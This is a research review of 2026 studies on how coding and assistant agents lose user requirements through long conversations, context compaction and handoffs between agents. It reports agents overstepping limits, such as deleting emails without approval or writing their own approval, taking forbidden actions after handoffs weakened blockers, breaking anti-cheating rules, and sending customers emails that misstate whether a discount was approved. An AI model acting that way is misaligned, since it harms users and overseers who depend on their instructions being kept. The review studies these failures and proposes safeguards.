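SpecPath's agents write code only after the conversation ends, but in practice agents write it throughout, and old code can become outdated just as old messages do. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied such sessions in *When the Specification Emerges*. They divided the methods from 20 machine learning papers from 2025 into 371 separately checkable components. For each paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 60 coding requests that began with a vague idea and ended with the published method. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex built the method request by request without seeing the paper. In the control, they received the whole paper in the first prompt.

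A judge model, whose scores closely matched those of two human annotators, rated each component from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful). The average is the *mean component faithfulness*, or MCF. The *dependency integration ratio*, or DIR, is the share of the functions and classes offered by standalone modules that the final system actually uses. The main score gives them equal weight:

IF50 = ½ × (MCF / 4) + ½ × DIR.

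| Agent and condition | MCF | DIR | IF50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, request by request | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code, whole paper | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex, request by request | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex, whole paper | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Yan and colleagues call the drop in faithfulness SLUMP. On the combined score, the drop was 0.116 for Claude Code, where the control did better on 16 of the 20 papers, and 0.071 for Codex, where the control did better on 14. Codex's component scores barely changed, so nearly all of its drop comes from using fewer of its own modules. About two thirds of Claude Code's drop has the same cause, and the rest concerns what its components do. Unused modules are weak evidence of drift here, because a session that tries and abandons several designs will leave some behind even if the final system is right.

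An agent can still lose a requirement by bypassing the module that implements it. In one session, the agent built a module that made the three updates to a model's data that the user had asked for, but the final system didn't use the module and left out one of the updates. The refund tool would have the same fault if an agent wrote a correct approval check for R2 and later wrote payment code that never called it. The agents' own tests seldom revealed such losses, since pass rates correlated only weakly with faithfulness.

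The control also had clearer information. The requests stated about two thirds of the components outright, but the agent had to infer most of the others from several messages, so the gap reflects both poor tracking and vaguer information. A better control would put all 60 requests into one message, as Laban and colleagues did with their fragments.

#### ProjectGuard

ProjectGuard, the remedy Yan and colleagues tested, keeps two records outside the conversation. One holds the design decisions the user has accepted, and the other lists the project's files, functions and classes. Before each request, a model uses both to brief the coding agent on relevant decisions and code to reuse.

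With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's MCF rose from 2.718 to 3.000, closing 90% of the gap to the control's 3.031. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181. The 90% compares overall averages, but when Yan and colleagues calculated the recovery for each paper separately, the mean was 51%. Individual results ranged from −200% to 250%, partly because some papers had only a tiny gap to recover. Codex had almost no MCF gap to begin with, though it did reuse more of its code. Yan and colleagues didn't compare ProjectGuard with simpler reminders, so the benefit may not depend on ProjectGuard's particular records.

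### Measuring the effect of outdated requirements

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tried to measure the damage outdated requirements do. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, starts with tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code or database queries. A simulated user begins with an altered version of the request and reaches the original by adding, deleting and replacing requirements. The user gives some requirements a wrong value and later corrects it. The user also adds false constraints and later withdraws them. The researchers kept only the false constraints that would change the grade if the model obeyed them.

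In a calibration on 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of outdated items increased. The conversations also grew from 13 turns to 37, so length might have been the cause. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final requirements for 125 tasks in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it got from a single message and far above the 0.469 it got when the requirements kept changing. In mathematics, however, it scored 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation, so the revisions did no additional harm there.

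On the same 125 tasks, eight models got 58% to 64% fully right from a single message, but only 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%. These losses are far larger than those Tack and colleagues found after two revisions, which suggests that the number of changes matters a lot.

Some failures had causes other than obeying an old requirement. Agents often left out a deleted item correctly but still got the task wrong. When a task involved calling software functions, they often put a new value in the wrong field. An agent would make the same mistake if it mistook "make it 500" for a cap on refunds.

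#### Giving the model a current list

StateForge, also by Zhang and colleagues, has a model update a list of active requirements after each message. It removes whatever the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it, and places the list just before the newest message. The table shows Qwen3.5-122B's results on conversations of medium difficulty.

| What the model received | Average score |
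|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a correct list | 0.549 |
| Only the final requirements, in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. A perfectly correct list of current requirements recovered only 44%, apparently because the prompt also contained the old conversation. This is a reason to start a new session with only the current list once the user has confirmed it.

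A reminder of the current requirements probably helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that a structured list works better than an ordinary recap. In a rerun, StateForge's structured list scored 0.428 and a plain recap that used as many model calls and as much text scored 0.441, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Taking over an existing project

Invented conversations may be tidier than real ones. For *Take It From Here* (2026), Wang, Fu and colleagues used the histories of 44 ongoing projects, averaging 181 messages each. They gave agents the history up to a point midway through a project, plus the next request, and asked which requirements would then apply. Six configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, gave no fully correct answers for the 312 requests that were clear enough to act on. One missing requirement or wrong detail made the whole answer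 count as wrong.

In a separate experiment, the agents had to make the requested change to the project itself. Across 37 requests, they delivered a working change without breaking anything in 4.95% of runs, or 11 of 222. Removing irrelevant messages from the history didn't help (2.70%). Supplying the correct requirements raised the rate only to 8.11%, or 18 runs. In those runs with correct requirements, the code built 96% of the time and kept its earlier behaviour 91% of the time, but the new feature passed its test only 9% of the time. For these projects, making the change was a bigger obstacle than knowing what to change. However, the 37 requests came from only seven projects, and each agent had one attempt of at most 30 minutes.

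### A requirements ledger

Wu and colleagues propose that an agent keep a ledger of requirements and consult it before editing any code. Each entry would have a permanent identifier, a scope and a status, such as active, superseded or cancelled. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of professional design work, uses similar records for evaluation. It links each requirement to the message it came from and allows the evaluator to exclude one only for an explicit reason. For the refund chat, a ledger might look like this:

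| Entry | Requirement | Added in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2.1 | a manager approves refunds over 200 euros | message 1 | replaced by R2.2 in message 3 |
| G | no refunds on gift cards | message 2 | withdrawn in message 4 |
| R2.2 | a manager approves refunds over 500 euros | message 3 | active |

A language model has to propose the entries because the chat is in prose, but an ordinary program can apply the update rule, so that each update changes only the entries it names. This would prevent a fault that Wang and colleagues observed, in which an agent listed the existing constraints correctly and then left some out when it rewrote the list for a new request. The program can also send the coding agent only the active entries, while the owner keeps the full history.

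Nobody has yet shown that such a ledger makes agents more successful. Wu and colleagues suggest comparing it with a summary of the same length, but StateForge tied with a plain recap, which is a reason not to expect a large difference. The better argument for a ledger is that the owner can check it. Three lines with a status are quicker to review than a chat of 200 messages, and each line cites the message to consult in a dispute.

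The owner should check withdrawals and replacements most carefully. If the agent wrongly adds a requirement, the owner may notice the tool doing something odd. But if the agent wrongly withdraws R2, the coding agent never sees the rule, and nothing looks wrong until the tool pays a large refund without approval.

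## When a session is summarised to free up context

The owner's instructions can also disappear without anyone withdrawing them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. An agent that works for hours accumulates more files, commands and test results than will fit. Most agent programs then use *compaction*, in which a model summarises the session and the agent continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out R6, the agent no longer has the instruction to ask before deleting records, even if it has asked every time so far.

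### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI do this. Details differ, but the usual sequence is:

1. The program counts the tokens in the session and starts compaction at a set threshold, often 90–95% of the context window.
2. It sends the history to a model with a fixed prompt, which asks for the work done so far, the next steps and anything else the agent needs to continue.
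3. The summary replaces the history.
4. The agent continues from the summary. The next compaction summarises that summary together with whatever has happened since.

The original history usually stays on disk but is no longer in the model's context. Summarising the full history again for every message would avoid building on old summaries, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

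When they summarise a session, many programs keep the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, word for word. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents the same rules through different channels and later asked them to do something the rules forbade. Summarising the session caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. The shop owner's six requirements are ordinary user instructions.

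An agent can also recover some information from its files. R5 is visible in the refund tool's code, in the field `amount_cents`, but R6 does not appear there because it governs what the agent does while it works. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much files help. They took tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three and stopped the agent a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the agent had to finish in no more actions than the original run needed.

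The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. In web research, the success rate fell from 52.9% when compaction happened at the quarter mark to 34.6% when it happened at the three-quarter mark. In coding, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The findings of a search exist only in the history, whereas a coding agent's edits are on disk. Even with no history and no summary, the agent finished 71.9% of the coding tasks from the three-quarter mark, compared with 15.6% when it restarted from the untouched project with the same number of actions.

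This test was severe because the agent had no spare actions to repeat lost work. The coding histories also averaged at most 5,500 tokens, far below the length at which a real program would compact them. The original request stayed in place word for word, so the failures show the effect of losing progress and findings, not the user's requirements.

### The inbox experiment

For requirements, the clearest demonstration is *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was prompted by a news report of an AI assistant that deleted a user's emails. The researchers filled a mailbox with 460 messages and asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest which ones to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool didn't ask for confirmation, so that instruction was the only safeguard. At 100,000 tokens the program compacted the session,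 and a scripted user then told the agent to keep going, without approving anything.

The agent deleted no emails in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times with a different phrase, such as "Continue."

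Later in the task, the agent had also read more of the inbox and might have been more likely to delete things anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore reran the 100 continuations from the same summaries, with the instruction repeated in the user's next message. Deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so the missing instruction accounts for at least half of the harm. The agent still deleted things in the remaining 13 sessions, despite the repeated instruction. In one, it wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn.

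### How many constraints survive

To measure this more broadly, Wang and colleagues built CONPACT. It has 15 side constraints, three of each of five types:

- action, such as drafting emails but not sending them
- information, such as never including the user's name
- process, such as searching the web before answering
- preference, such as choosing metric units
- output, such as replying only in bullet points

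The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 sessions of about 100,000 tokens in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. In most tests, they put it in the first user message. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. A human checked 50 verdicts and agreed with all of them.

The table gives the percentage of constraints that survived. "Plain" is a prompt from Anthropic's documentation for summarising the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, uses the "Sections" prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

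| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less informative words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, plain | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, plain | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, sections | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sections | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

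These 24 figures average 17%, the paper's headline result, but that average describes none of the methods well. The two methods that don't use a language model to summarise kept almost nothing, the four with open models averaged 9%, and the two with GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. The GPT-5.4-mini sessions were also longer, at about 220,000 tokens.

Fewer constraints survive summarisation as sessions get longer. In the tool-use setting, about 90% survived when the session was 10,000 tokens long. With gpt-oss-120b and the sections prompt, 59% survived at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The summaries hardly grew, from 533 tokens for the shortest sessions to 631 for the longest. In the 100,000-token sessions, the same model kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the latest message, just before the request for a summary. Important instructions are therefore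 most at risk when they come early. Summarising sooner would preserve more constraints each time, but it also means summarising more often, and each summary can lose something.

#### Effective retention

A constraint can survive in a summary without changing what the agent does. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked a model a two-choice question after compaction, with one answer that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. They define *effective retention* as

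ER = (C − C₀) / (C₁ − C₀).

C is the share of obedient answers after compaction. C₀ is the share when the model reads the full history with the constraint never mentioned, which shows how often it would choose the obedient answer anyway. C₁ is the share when the constraint comes directly after the summary, the most favourable case. A value of 1 means that compaction cost nothing, and 0 means that the constraint might as well not have existed. For gpt-oss-120b with the sections prompt in the tool-use setting, the result is

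(60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 28%.

The measure slightly overstates retention, because shortening the text can change the answers by itself. For example, LLMLingua-2 kept none of the constraints in that setting but still had an effective retention of 7.5%.

Models can have difficulty following an old instruction even without compaction. Given the full history, constraint included, the model chose the obedient answer 65.1% of the time. By the same formula, this means only 36% of the constraint's influence remained before any summarising. Compaction accounted for much more of the loss in a more realistic test, where the model could write freely and call tools. With six of the constraints, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, only slightly above the 27.8% for a model that had never received the constraint.

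#### Constraints from real projects

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the sessions in which coding agents worked on those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, yet models still chose the answer that followed the constraint 80–86% of the time after compaction. Perhaps many of these constraints, such as preserving existing behaviour, describe what a competent programmer would do anyway. There is no way to check this, because the agents had worked under the constraints from the start and there is no comparable history without them.

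### Keeping constraints out of the summary

A firmer instruction to keep constraints helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the plain prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. In the chat setting, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

Their better solution keeps lasting instructions in a separate list, so the summariser doesn't have to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives and adds any instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The program then attaches the list to the end of every summary. Between 90.3% and 95.1% of constraints survived in the three settings, and compliance rose to 93–96%. Chen tested a similar method, in which the program copies each rule back word for word after compaction,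 and violations fell to zero in all seven models.

A list that only grows would be a problem for the refund tool. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds instructions and skips duplicates, but they describe no step for removing one. When the owner raises the approval limit from 200 euros to 500, the list could end up with both limits, or the extractor could mistake the new limit for a repeat of the old one. The retention figures wouldn't reveal either error, or one-off requests recorded as lasting rules. A ledger that marks each entry as active or replaced would be a good way to handle changed instructions.

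### Good scores with missing rules

Losing this much often doesn't visibly harm agents' work on current benchmarks. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found in *You don't need long context* that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when they compacted their context frequently.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined scores and rules together. They ran models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on tasks that take hours: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. With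 only three papers and two programs, the experiment could have missed small effects, and the results for training models were too variable to interpret.

The summaries were different in the program-rebuilding tasks, which come from ProgramBench. Its prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. OpenCode's summary prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist. The table shows what the summaries omitted despite this request.

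| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Salle and colleagues attribute this to the design of benchmarks like these, which set one fixed goal and let the agent keep its work on disk. After compaction, the agent can reread its code and see what remains to be done, but no file contains the rule against using the internet. The score depends on the code, so losing the rule doesn't affect it.

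#### Does the loss grow with each compaction?

Across the three models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulation, since each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule.

But the mix of models behind the average also changes. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that drop the most rules, and the curve would rise even if no model got worse during a run. If each model always dropped rules at its average rate, and 92% of the summaries at the thirtieth compaction came from GPT-5.3-Codex and 8% from GPT-5.4, the average at that point would be exactly 2.65.

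The changing mix of models doesn't explain the start of the curve as easily. At those constant rates, equal numbers of summaries from the three models would be missing 1.67 rules on average. For the average to be 0.92, at least two thirds of the first summaries would have to come from Opus 4.6. So the loss probably grows within a run, though the changing mix may account for much of the later rise. Chen avoided this problem by varying the number of compactions directly, and violations rose from 0% with no compactions to 78% after four.

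#### Did missing rules lead to cheating?

Salle and colleagues state that cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started. Their timings support this only for Opus 4.6, where 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Most violations by the two GPT models came after a summary that had dropped the rule in question, but that proves little by itself because nearly all of their summaries had dropped something. A better test is to check each rule after each compaction, leaving out runs that had already cheated. Agents broke a missing rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a surviving rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be chance.

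In Chen's experiment, by contrast, agents broke the rule in 38% of episodes where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. The two results are compatible, because each of Chen's episodes ended with a request whose obvious answer broke the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer, while ProgramBench includes no request to go online. A missing rule does no harm until a task calls for the forbidden action, so the loss of R6 might go unnoticed for weeks and then matter when the agent clears out old test data.

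Chen also found that the choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow without being told. R3 and R6 are closer to the organisation-specific rules.

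### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Benchmarks have no user who keeps adding instructions, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of people's conversations with coding agents. They had Claude Sonnet 5 extract 269 constraints that were in force when compaction happened, then check whether the next summary included each one. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, or 75.5% according to a second judge model. They omitted only 6.2% of feature requirements, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

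The gap between 81% and Wang and colleagues' 17% has several causes. The largest is probably the model that writes the summary. Retention of inserted constraints was 9% with open models and 50% with GPT-5.4-mini. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, which runs stronger models than the small open ones that produced most of the results behind the 17% figure.

Real constraints are also easier to keep than inserted ones. A real constraint usually concerns the task, and the agent may repeat it along the way, whereas an instruction to write every number as a word is unrelated to the surrounding work. The surrounding text in CONPACT was artificial too. Each chat session joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first one no longer applied, even though it began "For the rest of this session". With the GitHub constraints,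 which involved no inserted instructions or joined conversations, the same open models kept about 25%, compared with 9% of the inserted constraints.

Finally, the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which CONPACT excludes by definition. Salle and colleagues also accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, whereas Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction. In SWE-chat, about 64% of instructions about how to work and what to leave alone survived, and the shop owner would be unhappy to lose about one in three. That figure is a better guide to R3 and R6 than either headline number, but it rests on only a few dozen constraints.

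### How short can a summary be?

Tirmazi and colleagues ask how long a summary needs to be. They treat compaction as a game in which one player sees the whole history and writes a summary of at most B bits. The other player then receives a question and must answer it from the summary alone. Their main theorem is that the smallest B that keeps the error below a chosen level equals the problem's *one-way communication complexity*, a long-studied quantity in computer science. It is the length of the shortest message that someone who has only the data can send so that someone who has only the question can answer it.

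A simple case shows where such limits come from. Suppose the history contains n independent yes-or-no facts, and a later question may concern any of them. There are 2ⁿ possible histories. Any two that differ in even one fact need different summaries, because otherwise the answer about that fact would be wrong for one of them. A summary that always allows a correct answer therefore needs at least n bits, however capable the model that writes it.

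The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent compacts only once.
- The summariser doesn't know the question in advance.
- Whoever picks the question hasn't seen the summary, so nobody can aim at its gaps.
- The agent has nothing but the summary to work from.
- Only the amount of information counts, not the effort of encoding or decoding it.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem guarantees that a short enough summary can't work, but not that a model can write or read the best possible one. Tirmazi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told Claude Opus 4.8 that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list, then had it compact the list through Anthropic's compaction service. Its answers were wrong 51–56% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it could still see the list. A Bloom filter,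 a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time in the same space. The model had written a general description of the addresses, which is useless for recognising any particular one.

Some loss is therefore unavoidable for a long list of files or test results, unless the agent can look the details up. The refund tool's six requirements, however, come to only about 45 words. The summaries in Wang and colleagues' experiments ran to several hundred tokens, so they had room for every constraint they dropped. The owner can also avoid the limit by keeping the requirements in a file, provided that the program puts them back into the model's context after each compaction. Saving the history to disk and leaving the agent to consult it is a weaker safeguard, because an agent that has lost R6 has no particular reason to look for it.

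## Passing requirements from one agent to another

An agent that continues from its own summary still has the same job and the same files. An agent that receives a *handoff*, a text that another agent writes to pass on work, has its own role, such as paying refunds or writing tests, and often can't see what the writer saw. The writer must judge what another agent's job will require, and the receiving agent can't easily notice what is missing.

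In one case from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, an orchestrator knew that the input field `file_data` held the contract a program had to review, but it left the field's name out of its free-text brief to a coding agent. The coding agent tried `content`, `data` and `b64` instead, so the program never read the contract. The orchestrator's instructions required "relevant context" but not an exact copy of the interface. Losses of this kind affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). Among compliance-review builds, the affected ones scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44.

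An agent's role can also give it a reason to change the message. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an "engineer" agent interpreted a technical report, a "designer" turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a "product manager" polished it. Only the engineer saw the report. GPT-5 rated the drift from report to advertisement on a scale from 1 to 10, where 4 to 6 means that important constraints are missing. The averages for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of 61 changes, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations and five were misrepresentations or fabrications. However, advertisements normally omit and exaggerate, and no version of the test let the later agents see the report, so the handoffs may not be the main cause.

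### When a requirement becomes a caveat

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) measures whether a requirement still restricts what the next agent may do, which this report calls *binding force*. It studies *blockers*, which are unmet conditions that forbid an action until someone resolves them. In one task, a user wanted to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but nobody had given the required security approval. The handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

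Every episode had three steps:

1. A reviewer with the full record identified the blocker.
2. A model wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, such as having to fit the blocker into an existing plan.
3. An executor, which saw the goal and the handoff but not the full policy or the hidden approval record, chose an action.

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, and the permissions never changed, so any loss happened afterwards.

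Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by four fields: its *stop status* (the action is forbidden for now), the unmet *prerequisite*, the *owner* who can resolve it, and the *fallback* (what the agent may do in the meantime). They call a blocker *deactivated* if the handoff omits essential parts of it or turns it into a caveat or a later check. They scored the executor's action separately, against the original permissions. A handoff can therefore mention a requirement without making it binding, and the executor may still comply with it.

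The table gives the main results as percentages of episodes.

| What happened to the blocker in the handoff | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly (control) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summarised over several steps (multihop compression) | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Summarised in a format that keeps its fields | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Left for the next agent to resolve (ownership deferral) | 76.7 | 60.8 |
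| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Set beside a similar past case or exception | 38.3 | 24.2 |

Multihop compression deactivated more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. If every forbidden action followed a deactivated blocker, then a third of the compressed handoffs that deactivated a blocker led to a forbidden action, compared with almost four fifths of the deferred handoffs that did so. This may be because deferral can make an old note look like authorisation while leaving nobody responsible for the approval. Compression more often only removes information, and 46% of the compressed handoffs still contained the safe fallback.

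The ranking of the two conditions isn't stable, though. In a separate test of compression, ordinary two-step summaries deactivated every blocker and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. Three-step summaries that also stressed delivery and agreement raised that rate to 83.3%. Very light summaries deactivated a quarter of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions, so a safe action is weak evidence that the handoff kept the blockers active.

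### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, to two executors. The researchers either repaired the handoff text or left it unchanged and changed the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restored all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Restored all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
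| Restored all except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |
| Same text, executor told to check visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Same text, strict authorisation instruction | 85.9% | 0.0% |

The authorisation checks almost eliminated forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker. A deactivated blocker matters when several agents use the same text. If a damaged brief for the refund tool goes to two agents, a check may stop the payment agent from paying 800 euros without approval, but the brief still won't show the agent writing the tests that such a test is needed. Checking the action is a good final safeguard, but someone also has to correct the brief.

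Another experiment restored one field at a time. Executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes without a repair, 73.4% with the prerequisite restored, 21.9% with the owner, 10.9% with the fallback and none with the stop status. Knowing that approval was missing made little difference unless the handoff also conveyed that the action had to wait. These repairs changed machine-readable status labels as well as the text, and restoring the fallback also replaced the recommended action, so just adding a sentence to a brief may have a smaller effect.

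### Would other agents behave this way?

Part of the result follows from the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative, use a fallback if there was an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor that went ahead after reading a caveat was doing as instructed, and the instructions nearly guaranteed that the stop status would have a strong effect. A more cautious agent might have asked for the policy. Still, some real pipelines restrict agents in a similar way. In Abdo and Brom's, for example, the agent that edits the files receives only one task.

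The tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions. The conditions also pushed agents to weaken requirements, for instance by repeating that the risk was low, so the rates don't show how often agents do this unprompted. In the multi-step conditions, a single model response simulated the whole chain. When Sun and colleagues ran the tasks in AutoGen and LangGraph, two frameworks for connecting agents, most blockers again lost their force under both multihop compression and ownership deferral. Multihop compression led to at least as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral in these runs, but there were only eight episodes per condition in each framework.

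The choice of model matters a lot. Two configurations of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced about four fifths of the forbidden actions in the main experiment, while GPT-5.4-mini produced none, even though it deactivated 22.7% of blockers. In a smaller validation set, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated only 2.9%. Today's best models may well do better, but multihop compression deactivated 70 of 72 blockers, so even the best of the six configurations must have deactivated at least 10 of its 12.

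The scoring of the handoffs seems sound overall. It relied partly on labels from the model that wrote the handoff, which might have been too generous or too harsh. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing the condition, and their majority verdict matched the original 93% of the time. It matched only 65% of the time on whether the owner was present, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

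### The four fields of R2

For an 800-euro refund that no manager has approved, a complete handoff of R2 would contain the following.

| Field | What the brief should contain | A weakened version |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not pay this refund yet. | Approval is outstanding. |
| Prerequisite | A manager must approve this particular refund. | Refunds like this usually get approval. |
| Owner | The manager on duty decides. | Someone should confirm. |
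| Fallback | Hold the refund and ask the manager. | (nothing) |

Every weakened version except the missing fallback still mentions the subject, so a search for "approval" would not reveal the problem. The table also shows a gap in R2 itself, since the shop owner never specified what the tool should do while it waits. An agent that asks questions between stages, as AgentAsk does, could ask about the empty field before anyone writes code.

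The same fields suit R6, where the prerequisite is the owner's answer and the fallback is to keep the record. They suit R3 less well, because no approval makes it acceptable to write directly to the ledger table, and they don't suit R5 at all. For R3 and R5, copying the requirement word for word is simpler, perhaps from the separate list of lasting instructions that protects constraints during compaction.

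A fixed format doesn't guarantee correct contents. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which structured data did no better than free text at preserving limits on how agents could use information. In their own pipeline, the orchestrator lists each requirement as an exact quotation with a condition that a program can test, and the program discards any quotation that isn't in the request. This prevents invented quotations, but the program can't detect missing requirements or incorrect conditions. With no attacker present, decisions broke a requirement in 11.1% of gpt-oss-20b runs using the full version of this method, which adds a digital signature, compared with 2.8% using an ordinary structured brief. For gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect a stricter format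 alone to work better.

### When an opinion becomes a decision

A handoff can also make a statement more binding than it was. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla et al., 2026) simulates a company in which six agents handle a customer's request for an 18% discount. In a meeting, a finance manager leans towards agreeing, but the pricing committee, which must approve the discount, has never received the request. Only the first agent sees the meeting transcript. The others use that agent's summary, directly or indirectly, to update the customer record, forecast sales, draft an email and decide whether to send it.

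In 150 runs with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, agents preserved what the discussion was about much better than how settled it was. Of the 146 first summaries that could be assessed, 137 (93.8%) omitted that the manager's view was only tentative. No more than 3.3% of the documents at any step misstated the scope of the discount.

In the first summaries, 2.1% misstated whether anyone had made a decision. The share rose to 28.7% in the customer record, where the status field had four possible values, none of which meant "one manager is in favour". In 38 runs (25.3%), the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount was approved or under review. Agents stopped incorrect information from reaching the customer in 60 of the 96 runs where it appeared, most often when the sales agent reviewed the email.

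When the customer record and the deal summary disagreed, the agent combining them chose the more committed version in 41 of 50 runs and never reported the conflict. Telling agents to prefer the less committed version reduced the number of runs with wrong emails from 9 of 30 to 5, and the agents sent the same number of emails overall. Adding four fields to the customer record increased the number of runs with wrong emails to 12. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that adding fields is no substitute for checking with the approver. After Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow, one model still sent a wrong email in 3 of 20 runs, but 20 runs are too few to show how much the repair helped.

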